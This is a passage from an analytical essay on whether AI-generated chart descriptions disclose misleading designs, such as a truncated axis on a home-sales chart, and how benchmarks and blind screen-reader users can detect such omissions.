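The most useful description comes last under both rules. If the disclosure had scored 0.99, that description would only have tied with the silent correction, and no other score for the disclosure would have put the description ahead.

The same logic, taken to its extreme, favors a blank caption. Huang and colleagues point out that a system could eliminate all factual errors by deleting every word, so they ask systems that correct captions to make as few edits as possible. This protects true sentences already in the caption but doesn't encourage a system to add a missing one.

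These properties are harmless if people use the metric only to find false statements, but they matter more when a system uses it to choose which description readers see. Suppose ChaTS-Pi has ten candidate descriptions of the home-sales chart, nine with the disclosure and one with only "rose 5.1%." If its checker rejects the disclosure, each of the nine loses half its sentences, and the system picks the tenth.

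Fact-checkers who work with text face a similar limit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers may infer more than the evidence supports. Formal methods are most useful for arithmetic claims. They could confirm that 16,303 is 5.1% more than 15,509, but not that a reader will understand the chart correctly.

Some fact-checking methods account for missing context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) treats it as a problem only if including it would change the verdict from true to false, or the reverse. This rule could catch "Home sales rose 30%" without dates, since a fact-checker who compared 2023 with 2018 would find a fall. It would not catch the failure to mention that the axis starts at 15,000, because "Home sales increased" is true either way.

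### Checking against a table or a picture

ChaTS-Critic compares a sentence with a table extracted from the chart, not with the chart itself. For the home-sales chart, the table would contain two years and two sales figures, but not where the axis starts. The examples in ChaTS-Critic's prompt label a claim false if the table doesn't mention it, so it would probably reject "The vertical axis starts at 15,000." It might also judge that the table contradicts the rest of the disclosure. The disclosure correctly says that the 2016 bar is about two and a half times as tall as the 2015 bar, but the 2016 figure in the table is only 1.05 times the 2015 figure.

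A checker that looks at the image can verify the axis but may still accept an exaggeration. Huang and colleagues judge magnitude errors by what "the chart shows," and the bars on the truncated home-sales chart rise steeply. An annotator who judged by how the bars look would accept "rose sharply" and might mark "rose slightly" as an error. The same annotator would reach the opposite verdicts on the faithful version of the chart, which plots the same data.

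A checker given only the table has good reason to question "sharply" but can't confirm the disclosure. A checker given only the picture can confirm the disclosure, but the picture also appears to support "sharply." A checker with both could compare the 5.1% rise with the heights of the bars, if its instructions said that words about size should match the data.

Breaking a description into simple facts can remove the wording that makes it misleading. When Wang and colleagues tested ways of checking chart descriptions, they found that extracting these facts sometimes reduced "significantly increase" to "increases," so the checker could not detect the exaggeration.

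Wang and colleagues compared four methods on 16 descriptions containing 938 points to check. A model that judged the original description directly against the image did best, with an F1 of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88. Extracting separate facts and checking them with code had a recall of only 0.73. They chose the direct method for their benchmark, ChartFI, so its checker's input at least includes the axis.

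### ChartFI's four scores

ChartFI, released in May 2026, scores what a description includes as well as whether it is accurate. Its 896 charts come from scientific papers, 714 of them in computer science. Wang and colleagues started with about 303,000 figures and kept charts complex enough to support several findings. For each chart, GPT-5.2 drafted a reference description, Gemini 3 Pro revised it using text from the paper, and three of the researchers checked the result. The references average 241 words.

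The benchmark has four scores:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of a description's facts that are correct.
- **Coverage** measures how well its facts match those in the reference.
- **Informativeness** gives more weight to trends and context than to facts about how the chart is built.
- **Acuity** is Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the description uses specialist knowledge to explain the chart.

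The table shows five of the seven models tested.

| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | Informativeness | Acuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 3.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 3.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.89 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.76 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 2.18 |

GPT-5.4 got about 95% of its facts right, but its Coverage was only 0.34. That score doesn't show that it left out two-thirds of what readers needed.

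Coverage is an F1 score. If the reference contains *R* facts, the model's description contains *M*, and *N* of them match, then:

Coverage = 2*N* / (*M* + *R*)

Suppose the reference has 20 facts. A description with 10 facts, 5 of which match, scores 10/30, or 0.33. A description with 40 facts, 10 of which match, scores 20/60, also 0.33. The second includes twice as many of the reference facts but loses points for its other facts, even if they are true and useful.

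The score also depends on who wrote the reference. When Wang and colleagues replaced 43 references with descriptions by the charts' creators, Coverage generally fell. Two Qwen models did comparatively well against the new references because their descriptions matched many facts about how the charts were built. The matching is also imperfect, since the software can classify two versions of the same finding as different types of fact.

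If a reference leaves out a misleading axis, a description can even lose Coverage by mentioning it. Suppose a reference for the home-sales chart contains four facts, none about the axis, and a model's description gives three of them. Its Coverage is 6/7, or 0.86. If the model adds that the axis starts at 15,000, Coverage falls to 6/8, or 0.75. If the reference had included the axis as a fifth fact, the same addition would have raised Coverage from 0.75 to 0.89. Coverage can therefore detect a misleading omission only if the reference includes the omitted fact.

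ChartFI also does not detect exaggerated trends. It stores trends only as directions, such as "increase" or "decrease," so "rose sharply" and "rose slightly" would match the same reference fact.

Wang and colleagues report that their scores agree well with human ratings. Six experts rated 80 descriptions, and the rank correlation was 0.81 for Faithfulness and 0.79 for both Coverage and Informativeness, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the researchers had first explained their scoring criteria to the experts, so the agreement is good evidence that the software applies those criteria as intended, but weaker evidence that the criteria identify what readers need.

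### How mentioning the axis lowers Informativeness

Informativeness assigns each fact a weight according to its level, from L1 (how the chart is built) to L4 (outside context), and takes the average. The base weights *b* are 1 for L1, 6 for L2, and 7 each for L3 and L4. Wang and colleagues chose them after experiments with different charts and styles of description. The formula then adjusts them for *p*, the share of the reference description at each level:

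weight of level *l* = *b*ₗ*e*^*p*ₗ / Σ *b*ₖ*e*^*p*ₖ

If the reference divides its facts equally among the four levels, the exponential terms cancel. The weights are then the base weights divided by their sum, 21. Suppose a description has three L3 sentences, each with one fact, and the writer considers adding a fourth sentence:

| Description | Calculation | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Three L3 sentences | (7 + 7 + 7) / (3 × 21) | 0.333 |
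| With "The vertical axis starts at 15,000" (L1) | (7 + 7 + 7 + 1) / (4 × 21) | 0.262 |
| With "Low interest rates caused the rise" (L4) | (7 + 7 + 7 + 7) / (4 × 21) | 0.333 |

The true sentence about the axis lowers the score by about a fifth, while a guess about interest rates doesn't lower it. The guess might reduce the Faithfulness score, but Informativeness doesn't depend on whether a fact is true. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest Faithfulness of the seven models but the second-highest Informativeness.

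Adjusting the weights to the reference doesn't solve this. Even if a reference consisted entirely of L1 facts, the L1 weight would rise only from 1 to *e* (about 2.7), which is still less than half the L2 weight. Adding an L1 fact therefore lowers the score of any description that contains anything above L1. A full disclosure might lower the score a little less, because the software could count the comparison of bar heights as a separate, higher-level fact. If the software counted that comparison as L3, the score in the example would be 0.276.

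Wang and colleagues give L1 a low weight because they want the text to interpret the chart instead of repeating it. They argue that when a caption lists axis labels and colors, readers waste effort looking back and forth to match the words to the picture.

However, the sentence about the axis gives new information to a reader who can't see the chart. ChartFI's opening sentence calls chart descriptions "essential for accessibility," but this score penalizes descriptions for including information that such a reader can't get elsewhere.

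For sighted readers, the argument is also weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people tended to discount text that emphasized something inconspicuous in a chart without explaining it, and kept the most visible feature as the main message. Readers could do the same with a caption that says only "rose 5.1%" beside two very unequal bars. A sentence about the axis would supply the missing explanation. That sentence should also qualify for Wang and colleagues' exception for visual details that support a larger point, but the formula can't account for the exception because it gives every L1 fact the same weight.

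### What a suitable test would need

A test for misleading omissions has to start from what readers need to know. Researchers could first collect written descriptions of paired charts, such as those Mahbub and colleagues made for their Deception Score.

Evaluators could take the share of misleading charts on which a model discloses the distortion and subtract the share of faithful charts on which it wrongly reports one. A model that discloses 70% of the distortions and gives false warnings on 10% of the faithful charts would score 60 percentage points. A model that never mentions a distortion would score zero, as would one that adds the same warning to every description.

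Each misleading chart also needs a list of facts that a description must state. For the home-sales chart, the list could include that sales rose by about 5%, that the axis starts at 15,000, and that the bars exaggerate the rise. The people who made the pair know which distortion they added, so they can write much of the list without the disagreements that arise over real charts. They would still have to consider what the chart is about. For a fever chart whose axis starts at 36°C, the list might include the axis range, but it would not include a claim that the chart exaggerates the fever.

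Researchers should report the share of required facts that a description states separately from its factual accuracy. If they averaged the two, a description with no errors and no required facts would score 0.5, the same as one that stated half the required facts and got half its sentences wrong.

Asking a model to find omissions without such a list may not work. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), a study of video captions, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the important defects in each caption while watching the video. The number of defects it listed barely distinguished captions that people had accepted from those they had rejected (AUC 0.558, where 0.5 is chance).

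Another approach is to test whether questions about an image can be answered from its description alone. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 657 images, including 178 documents, and 33,027 multiple-choice questions. A vision-language model describes each image, then a text-only model, Qwen2.5 72B, uses the description to answer questions about the image. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Most questions also have the option "Cannot answer from the caption," which scores 1/*K* + 0.05, where *K* is the number of other options. With four other options, that is 0.30, so a caption that leaves a question open scores higher than one that leads to a wrong answer.

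Short captions lost much of the information. On the document images, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.7 out of 100 when asked for a very long caption and 46.3 when asked for a very short one, which is closer to typical alt text. Across all the models, the prompt "Describe this image in detail" produced captions of about 317 words that had nearly all the benefit of longer ones. Giving models a long list of topics to cover usually made their captions less useful, because the models often filled in the list like a form. On documents, GPT-5 scored 90.8 with the simple request and 72.4 with the list.

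The next table shows the scoring rule applied to three invented questions about the home-sales chart, each with four options besides "cannot answer." The questions are about what percentage sales grew by, where the axis starts, and how the bars' heights compare. The scores are based on a reader who takes "sharply" to mean a large percentage and "5.1%" to mean that the bars are almost equal.

| Description | Growth | Start of axis | Bar heights | Average |
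|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Rose sharply" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "Rose 5.1%" | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.43 |
| "Rose 5.1%," plus disclosure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The disclosure now ranks first, and "rose sharply" ranks last because it leads to a false belief. The silent correction gets credit for the right percentage but loses points for giving the wrong idea of the chart.

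CaptionQA might miss the omission, because its chart topics include axis labels, units, trends and whether a scale is linear or logarithmic, but not where an axis starts. The gap should be cheap to fill, since Yang and colleagues estimate that adding a subject area with about 10,000 questions costs $40 to $60 in model fees and takes one day of an expert's time. New questions about axes should not be yes-or-no, because that format has no "cannot answer" option and a model can guess the answer.

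A similar test on photographs shows that accuracy can reveal little about omissions. In *CapProbe*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 captioning models with 25,650 questions, which a text-only model tried to answer from the captions. The answers it gave were right 93–94% of the time for every captioning model, but the share of questions it could answer ranged from 36% for GPT-4o's captions to 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-4o had the lowest share answered even though it had the highest accuracy on answered questions. Some questions may have gone unanswered more because the text-only model was cautious than because a fact was missing, since a different text-only model might have inferred the answer.

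A model's error rate does not reliably indicate its omission rate either. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* compared the two rates across six models that describe videos. They were uncorrelated with one method of detecting omissions (*r* = −0.02) but rose together with another (*r* = 0.71). Six models are too few to settle the question, but the result is a good reason to measure omissions directly.

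One existing chart metric, the Visual Consistency Score designed by Lim and colleagues, might already detect when a description omits a truncated axis. It redraws a chart from its description and compares the two images. From "rose 5.1%, from 15,509 in 2015 to 16,303 in 2016," a program would probably draw two nearly equal bars on an axis starting at zero, which would look quite different from the truncated original. If the description mentioned the truncation, the program could reproduce the original more closely. But the score doesn't distinguish facts that prevent a misunderstanding from those that only affect appearance, so describing the bars' color might raise it too.

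Tests that use a text-only model as the reader may also miss false beliefs that a caption would give people. The model that answers CaptionQA's questions is told to rely only on the caption, and it chose "cannot answer" about 93% of the time when it had no caption. People who hear "rose 5.1%" have no such instructions, and may picture two almost equal bars without realizing that they are guessing. The model might choose "cannot answer" when asked about the bars, and the test would then record a harmless gap instead of a false belief. Researchers therefore also need to ask people what they think the chart looks like.

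## What screen-reader users receive and whether they can check it

Screen-reader users usually can't check a chart description by looking at the chart, as a sighted person can. They depend on the text that comes with the chart and on anything else they can compare that text with.

### What comes with a chart

In 2021 Lundgard and Satyanarayan found that charts on news websites, including those of the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*, usually had neither captions nor alt text. Many of the sites hid the charts from screen readers, so a blind visitor wouldn't know they were there. When Apple's screen reader did reach a chart made with D3, a popular web charting library, it usually read out a jumble of coordinates and shape properties. Of the 30 blind people who took part in their study, 19 came across inaccessible charts at least several times a week.

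In *SeeChart* (Alam, Islam and Hoque, 2023), 15 people who had been blind since birth said in interviews that alt text for charts rarely contained anything specific about the chart or its data. The paper also cites an experiment in which screen-reader users extracted information from online charts 61% less accurately than sighted people and took about three times as long.

Even specialists in technology design often leave the main point out of their chart descriptions. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied* (Eliza and Rahman) cites an analysis of alt text in human-computer interaction papers, which found that only 31% of the descriptions included major trends or comparisons. That figure excludes charts with no alt text, so the share among all charts can't be higher. It also doesn't show how many descriptions gave an axis range.

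None of these figures measures how many charts across the web lack alt text, and the interviews are several years old. More recent evidence covers websites in general. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (Kientsch, Neuhauss and Mallona, 2026) cites an evaluation that found severe accessibility problems in 74.8% of life-science data portals and 69.1% of journal websites.

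In 2021, one of Lundgard and Satyanarayan's participants called automatic descriptions a waste of time and said of inaccessible charts, "I just move on." A reader who finds a chart without alt text can now ask for a description from ChatGPT, from apps made for blind users such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, or from Picture Smart AI in the JAWS screen reader. Kientsch, a blind bioinformatician, and her colleagues write that AI descriptions are sometimes excellent and have made older figures without alt text more usable. They also list common failures, including invented labels, misread axis ranges and confident accounts of trends that the data don't support.

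### What blind readers want to hear

Lundgard and Satyanarayan tested which of their four levels of content were most useful by asking 30 blind and 90 sighted people to rank chart descriptions from least to most useful. They prepared four descriptions, one per level, for each of 15 charts. Each blind participant ranked the four descriptions of every chart, and each sighted participant did so for five charts, which gave 450 complete rankings from each group.

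Sighted readers preferred trends (L3) and outside context (L4). Blind readers preferred statistics (L2) and trends, and ranked context much lower. Nineteen of the 30 blind readers said descriptions should leave out the writer's interpretations and background information, compared with only 4 of the 90 sighted readers.

Blind and sighted readers usually ranked facts about how the chart was built (L1) last, but blind readers ranked them first 101 times out of 450, and sighted readers 87 times. Comments from the blind readers help explain these divided rankings. Twelve said the best description would combine several levels. One called descriptions that covered only the axes and colors "almost useless," while another thought L1 combined with statistics or trends would make "a great description."

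These rankings give little reason to leave a misleading axis out of a description. Participants had to choose between a description with only L1 facts and one with only trends. Nobody asked them whether a description of a trend should also include a sentence about an axis that starts at 15,000. The researchers also selected the charts for variety in type, topic and difficulty, not for misleading designs, so the axis range may rarely have changed what a trend meant.

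The blind readers' dislike of interpretation suggests that a disclosure should stick to facts a reader can judge, such as "The axis starts at 15,000, so the second bar is about two and a half times as tall as the first." Adding "The agency exaggerated the rise to hurry buyers" would be a guess about motives, the kind of commentary many of them objected to. One participant wanted "the time and space to interpret the numbers for myself." Another wanted to know how a layperson sees the chart. That person was mainly asking for simpler language, but readers can't tell from the sales figures alone how the home-sales chart looks to a layperson.

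The blind participants may have known more about charts than most people. The researchers recruited them through friends and Twitter, and the participants rated their own understanding of data visualization at 6.3 out of 7 on average. Less experienced readers may have a greater need for a sentence explaining how the axis affects the bars.

### Questions blind readers ask

Blind readers' questions also show an interest in how charts are built. *Touching or Chatting* (He, McCracken and colleagues, 2026) reviews three earlier studies in which blind people asked questions about charts. In one, a person secretly stood in for the software and answered questions about four charts. The other two tested working systems. *VizAbility* (Gorniak, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents one that covers common types such as bar charts and maps, and *MAIDR Meets AI* (Seo, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) presents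 the other.

Across the three studies, people often asked what type of chart it was and how it was laid out, and they found the answers harder to follow when the chart type was unfamiliar. These questions are about L1 content, which most readers ranked last. This suggests that people need L1 content to make sense of the rest, even if they don't find it useful alone. However, someone who asks how the bars are arranged may still not learn where the scale starts.

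### Verification disability and compelled reliance

Elavsky and Bearfield say people have a "verification disability" when a model gives them information without an adequate way to test it. The term draws on the social model of disability, which attributes disability to barriers in the environment rather than to people's bodies. On this view, blindness alone doesn't create the problem, and a sighted analyst also has a verification disability if their software passes chart descriptions from one model to another and never displays the charts.

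The result is "compelled reliance," in which a person has no reasonable alternative to trusting the model completely. Elavsky and Bearfield argue that this trust isn't naive, because when a system is mostly correct, someone who always distrusts it will do worse overall than someone who always trusts it.

Trusting every description can be the better policy even if being misled once outweighs the benefit of several good descriptions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good description is worth 1 point to a reader, a misleading one loses the reader 10 points, and 5% of descriptions mislead. A reader who trusts them all gains an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45 points per chart, while one who ignores them all gains nothing. If only 1% misled, the average gain from trust would be 0.89 points per chart, and the reader would have even less reason to be on guard for a misleading one.

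A reader can do better by checking, provided that the check works. Let *q* be the share of descriptions that mislead, *c* the cost of being misled, *d* the share of misleading descriptions that a check would catch, and *k* the cost of the check in time and effort. Checking every description is worthwhile if

*q* × *d* × *c* > *k*

With *q* at 5% and *c* at 10, a check that catches 80% of misleading descriptions saves 0.40 points per chart, while one that catches 10% saves 0.05. If each check subtracts 0.1 points, only the first is worth making. A check that is good at finding wrong numbers can therefore be worth making for those errors but not for omissions.

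Elavsky and Bearfield also worry about who is responsible for the harm. If a person writes a damaging description, the reader can hold that person or their employer responsible. If a model writes it, responsibility could fall on the model's developer, the maker of the app or the organization that chose to use it, and each can blame the others.

Their argument appears in a position paper, and interviews suggest that "completely" is too strong. Many disabled people rely on AI without trusting it, as reflected in the title of a 2026 study by Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*. In September 2026, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter reported in *More Than Just Access* on interviews with 19 blind and low-vision people in the United States, who used AI for tasks such as drafting emails but preferred to ask a person about financial or medical matters.

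This is a sensible way to limit harm, but as Dey and colleagues point out, it assumes that people can tell in advance which answers will matter. That is difficult with charts, because someone might ask about the home-sales chart out of curiosity, then remember the answer months later when deciding whether to buy a house.

### Would a check reveal the missing axis?

Blind people have developed many ways of checking AI tools. The table applies the main ones to two faulty descriptions of the truncated home-sales chart. One wrongly states that sales more than doubled, and the other gives the correct rise of 5.1% but does not mention the axis.

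| Check | "Sales more than doubled" | "Sales rose 5.1%," without the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Helps someone who knows the housing market | Gives no reason for doubt |
| A second model | Helps if the second model reads the chart correctly | Helps only if the second model mentions the axis |
| Follow-up questions | May produce a correction or a repeated error | Work if the reader asks about the axis or the bars |
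| A sighted person | Helps if they read the labels | Helps if they describe how the bars look |
| The data table | Shows the error | Confirms the 5.1% |

No study seems to have measured how often these checks expose a misleading chart. Most of the evidence comes from interviews about everyday tasks, and the few experiments with charts were about exploring data or learning chart types. Judgments about how well each check would work for a truncated axis therefore rely partly on evidence from other cases.

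### Checking against what the reader already knows

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023. Twenty-five were totally blind and one had low vision. Before each interview, the researchers asked for three examples of AI output in which the participant had high, low or uncertain confidence. All 26 used Seeing AI, mostly for things like mail, packaging and clothes, and seven used Be My AI, which then ran on GPT-4.

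Many participants tested the tools on things they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands of tequila that the bar didn't sell. Dey and colleagues describe a participant who similarly caught a mistaken measurement because they knew the subject, not because the output included any warning that it might be wrong. They observe that people often turn to AI for things they have no other way of finding out, where this check is most needed but least reliable.

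Users can also miss plausible mistakes. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants had a work document with the date "10/01," meaning January 10. The app Seeing AI read this out as an instruction to complete the paperwork by October 1. Someone who heard the original "10/01" might have noticed the ambiguity, but the app replaced it with a clear and reasonable-sounding date.

Knowing the housing market helps a reader judge claims about sales, but "rose 5.1%" is true, so they have no reason to question it. They are more likely to notice an omission if they know how charts work. The participant with the misread date also complained that Seeing AI read out the questions on forms without mentioning the checkboxes or the blank spaces for answers. Every word it read could be correct, but the participant noticed the omission because they knew that forms have blanks.

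A screen-reader user who knows that bar charts have a value axis can notice when a description doesn't say where the axis starts. But if most descriptions of well-designed charts also leave this out, the user can't tell from the omission which charts are misleading. They would have to ask about the axis every time.

### Asking a second model

Comparing models' descriptions has become easy. In *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani et al., 2025), one blind person says that Picture Smart AI usually offers two descriptions of an image, and that Claude's tends to be more general and ChatGPT's more detailed. Kientsch et al. recommend comparing models' descriptions of scientific figures and asking colleagues about them, but say this workaround doesn't fully solve the problem.

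Seo and colleagues built such comparisons into an extension of *MAIDR* (2024), a system that presents charts through sound, braille and text. The extension adds a chatbot that shows several AI answers side by side. Eight blind and low-vision people used it to interpret box plots, which show the median, quartiles and outliers of a set of data. The researchers asked them to think aloud, recorded what they did and interviewed them. Participants compared the answers for consistency, reworded their questions and checked claims against the sound. Those who knew more about data were better at catching errors. Some found it tiring to keep track of several answers.

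When models disagree, the reader knows that at least one may be wrong, but not which one. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study photographed a room, and one app reported a clock where another reported a hat. The participant was unsure whether the object was either.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that a description is right, because a misleading chart tends to lead different models to make the same mistake, as it did with Li and colleagues' web agents. For example, two models that both misread an inverted axis would agree that sales fell when they actually rose.

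Models can also share a habit of leaving things out. Suppose that each of two models omits the axis from a share *p* of its descriptions. If ρ is the correlation between their omissions, the share of charts for which both leave it out is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 80% and the omissions are independent (ρ = 0), both models omit the axis 64% of the time. This rises to 72% if ρ is 0.5. If the models always omit the axis for the same charts (ρ = 1), it is 80%, and the second model adds nothing. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for chart descriptions, but it is probably well above zero, because models learn from similar captions. For instance, ChatGPT and Claude both omitted the downward direction of the bars in the game of telephone.

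If only one model mentions the axis, the reader still may not realize that it matters. "Sales rose 5.1%" doesn't contradict "Sales rose 5.1% on an axis that starts at 15,000," so a reader who expects one model to be more detailed than the other could assume the axis is unimportant, unless the description also explains how it affects the bars.

### Asking follow-up questions

Readers can uncover an omission by asking follow-up questions. If a reader asks where the vertical axis starts and how tall the second bar is compared with the first, a model that reads the home-sales chart correctly will answer that the axis starts at 15,000 and the second bar is about two and a half times as tall. Together with the 5.1% rise, these answers give the reader nearly all the information a disclosure would.

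The difficulty for screen-reader users is knowing what to ask about a chart. In a study reported in July 2026, He et al. examined this problem through interviews with 12 blind and low-vision people, averaging more than two hours each. Each person learned to read two unfamiliar types of chart: violin plots, which use the width of a shape to show how data are distributed, and clustered heatmaps, which show values as colored cells and group similar rows together. They had written instructions and a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 for both types, and a 3D-printed example to touch for one. They then used the chatbot to explore new data in the same types of chart.

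Four of the 12 asked the chatbot no questions while learning either chart type, and five asked questions about only one. Most of these nine said the instructions were clear enough, but some of their later answers about the charts were wrong. One person found the violin plot hard to understand but asked no questions, "because I don't know what to ask it."

Touching an example seemed to help people think of questions. One participant said it helped them understand "what to ask," and then asked more specific questions about the type of chart they had touched. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred to learn with the printed model, the instructions and the chatbot together. But their measured understanding didn't improve. With the printed model, 30.0% of answers about the chart type were fully correct, compared with 31.7% without it, and scores for overall understanding of the new data were identical.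 The study was small and the lessons lasted about 18 minutes, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Another obstacle is that a chatbot may answer without looking at the chart. He and colleagues told theirs, which could open the chart image and the data, to answer from general knowledge unless the participant asked about the specific chart or the question clearly required exact values or visual details. This saved time and suited their lessons. In an everyday tool, the same rule could keep the model from examining a misleading axis unless the reader thought to ask about it.

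Asking a new question is more useful than repeating the same one. A blind researcher on *Everyday Uncertainty* used Be My AI to learn about a radiator's control panel. He switched its buttons on and off and kept rewording his questions to see whether the answers changed. He learned that some of the details were wrong only when he checked with his partner. For example, the app had described the power button as green when it was unlit. Similarly, a model that repeats "rose 5.1%" will be consistent and correct but will still leave out the axis.

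A reader can ask a broad question such as "Is this chart misleading?" without knowing about axes, but it invites false alarms like those in the Misviz tests. Specific questions about the scale and the bars are safer because the model can answer them for a sound chart without reporting a flaw, though it can still misread an axis or invent an answer. Many participants in *MAIDR Meets AI* wanted the model to point out notable patterns and anomalies without being asked, which would spare them from guessing what was missing.

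### Asking a sighted person

The blind researcher's partner could see the panel and so found what repeated questions had not revealed. A sighted person can do the same for a chart, but the answer may depend on how the reader asks. If a blind reader asks a friend, "Did home sales rise 5.1%?", the friend can check the labels, do the calculation and say yes. If the reader asks, "What does this chart look like to you?", the friend might say that sales more than doubled. The mismatch with the 5.1% would show that something was odd about the chart.

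So it is better for the reader to ask for the friend's impression before mentioning what the AI wrote. If the chart misleads the friend, that impression is evidence of the distortion. If they simply discussed the chart, the friend's impression could instead persuade the reader that the correct figure was wrong.

Sighted help is also limited, and asking for it can be a social burden. Alharbi and colleagues' participants planned to ask trusted people about important matters and checked smaller ones when someone happened to be nearby. One doubted Be My AI's description of a vending machine in a school staff room and asked a colleague, who confirmed it was there. Dey and colleagues' participants valued AI partly because it let them ask fewer favors of friends and family. They would lose much of that benefit if they had to ask a sighted person about every chart.

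### Checking the data, or the shape of the chart

People can check a summary by reading the original. One participant in *Everyday Uncertainty* has ChatGPT summarize an article to learn its structure, then reads the whole article because he doesn't "totally believe" the summary. For a chart description, the nearest equivalent is reading the data table, which can reveal a wrong value, a reversed trend or a mistaken calculation.

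But many blind readers can't get the table. Alam and colleagues' interviewees said they could rarely reach a chart's data points and, even when they could, had trouble finding trends and outliers by moving from one value to the next. One of the researchers' example charts shows sales for 42 months. A sighted reader can see the overall trend quickly, but a screen-reader user has to hear and remember dozens of numbers. Long descriptions have the same problem. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer note in *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) that a short description may leave out detail a reader needs, while an exhaustive one can make a reader listen to a lot of text to look up one thing.

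The home-sales table has only two values, so it is easy to check, but it does not show the chart's axis. It would confirm the 5.1% and so make the reader more confident in an incomplete description. A reader who checked ten descriptions against their tables and found every number correct would have good reason to trust the numbers in the eleventh, but would still not know whether the model mentions misleading axes. A table with more data than the chart can help readers notice selective dates. If it includes sales figures for 2018 and 2019, for example, they can tell that a chart starting in 2020 left those years out.

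Sound that software generates from the data has a similar limitation, because the reader hears the software's choice of scale rather than the designer's. If the software gives the lowest value its lowest note and the highest value its highest note, the two years of home sales will be at opposite ends of its range, and a rise of 5.1% will sound enormous whether or not the chart's axis is truncated. If the scale of notes starts at zero, the two notes will be close together and the rise will sound small.

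A raised copy of the actual chart would let a blind reader feel that the second bar was two and a half times as tall as the first. The printed models in He and colleagues' study instead taught people how a type of chart works, and participants then explored new data without a raised copy. One participant expected that it would "be a while" before people could print such models on a whim, and thought that many blind people would meanwhile be happy with a text description and a chatbot, if the chatbot was accurate enough.

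## Extracting the data before describing the chart

Blind readers often can't get a chart's data table, but a model can try to rebuild one from the image. Rebuilding the table may also protect the model from a misleading design. If it writes down the numbers first and then works only from them, a tall bar or a steep line can no longer affect its answer.

*DePlot* (Liu and Eisenschlos, 2022) introduced this two-step method. Given one worked example in its prompt, a language model that answered from the tables DePlot extracted did 29.4% better on human-written questions than the best earlier system, which had been trained on thousands of examples.

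On the truncated home-sales chart, the method works like this:

1. A vision-language model copies the chart into a table, with 15,509 homes in 2015 and 16,303 in 2016.
2. A text-only model receives the table and a question, such as how much sales increased.
3. The text-only model calculates (16,303 − 15,509) / 15,509 and answers 5.1%.

The faithful chart should give the same table and therefore the same answer.

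### Six remedies on the same charts

Tonglet and colleagues compared this method with five others on the same misleading and ordinary charts they had used to test accuracy. They used three open models that had scored below random guessing on the misleading charts: Qwen2-VL 7B, Ovis1.6 9B and InternVL2.5 8B. A text-only model, Qwen2.5 7B, answered the questions from tables and wrote the code for redrawn charts. The changes below are in percentage points, calculated from the paper's detailed results and averaged across the three models.

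| Remedy | What the answering model receives | Misleading charts | Ordinary charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Image and a definition of its misleader | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Axes | Image and extracted axis labels | +0.9 | −1.9 |
| Table | Image and extracted table | +1.4 | −4.9 |
| Table and axes | Image and both extracts | +2.1 | −3.5 |
| Table-based answering | Extracted table only | +18.4 | −7.0 |
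| Redrawing | New chart drawn from the extracted table | +8.9 | −3.5 |

Table-based answering was the most effective. Tonglet and colleagues report that it raised scores by 15.4 to 19.6 points, depending on the model, but lowered them by up to 8.5 points on ordinary charts. (Their detailed results imply a slightly higher maximum gain, 20.3, and maximum loss, 8.9.) They attribute the loss to extraction errors, which put wrong values in the table or leave out information. When the text-only model reasoned step by step, the loss nearly disappeared for Qwen2-VL and became a small gain for InternVL2.5.

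Redrawing significantly helped two of the three models and did not significantly harm any of them on ordinary charts. The new chart uses Matplotlib's default settings, which undo an inverted axis but not every truncated one. Matplotlib normally starts bars at zero but fits the axis of a line chart to the data, so a truncated line chart may come out truncated again. The code failed for about a fifth of scatter plots and stacked bar charts, and the model then had to use the original image.

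None of the four remedies that kept the original image produced a significant improvement. The warning gained at most 4.9 points, even though it named the chart's actual misleader, which a real system would first have to detect. Poor reading of the axes was not the main obstacle either. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, the models extracted the axes correctly for 20 to 25 but still answered wrongly on at least 15 of those. A model can evidently have a value such as "15,000" in its prompt and still judge by the height of the bars.

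### Right answers from wrong tables

The gain from table-based answering doesn't mean that the tables were accurate. Tonglet and colleagues checked the tables that InternVL2.5 extracted from charts with the most common misleaders:

| Misleader | Charts | Correct tables |
|---|---|---|
| Marks out of proportion to labels | 7 | 85.7% |
| Truncated axis | 21 | 81.0% |
| Cherry-picked data | 6 | 66.7% |
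| Uneven tick intervals | 12 | 50.0% |
| Inverted axis | 26 | 15.4% |
| 3D effects | 12 | 8.3% |
| Dual axes | 8 | 0% |

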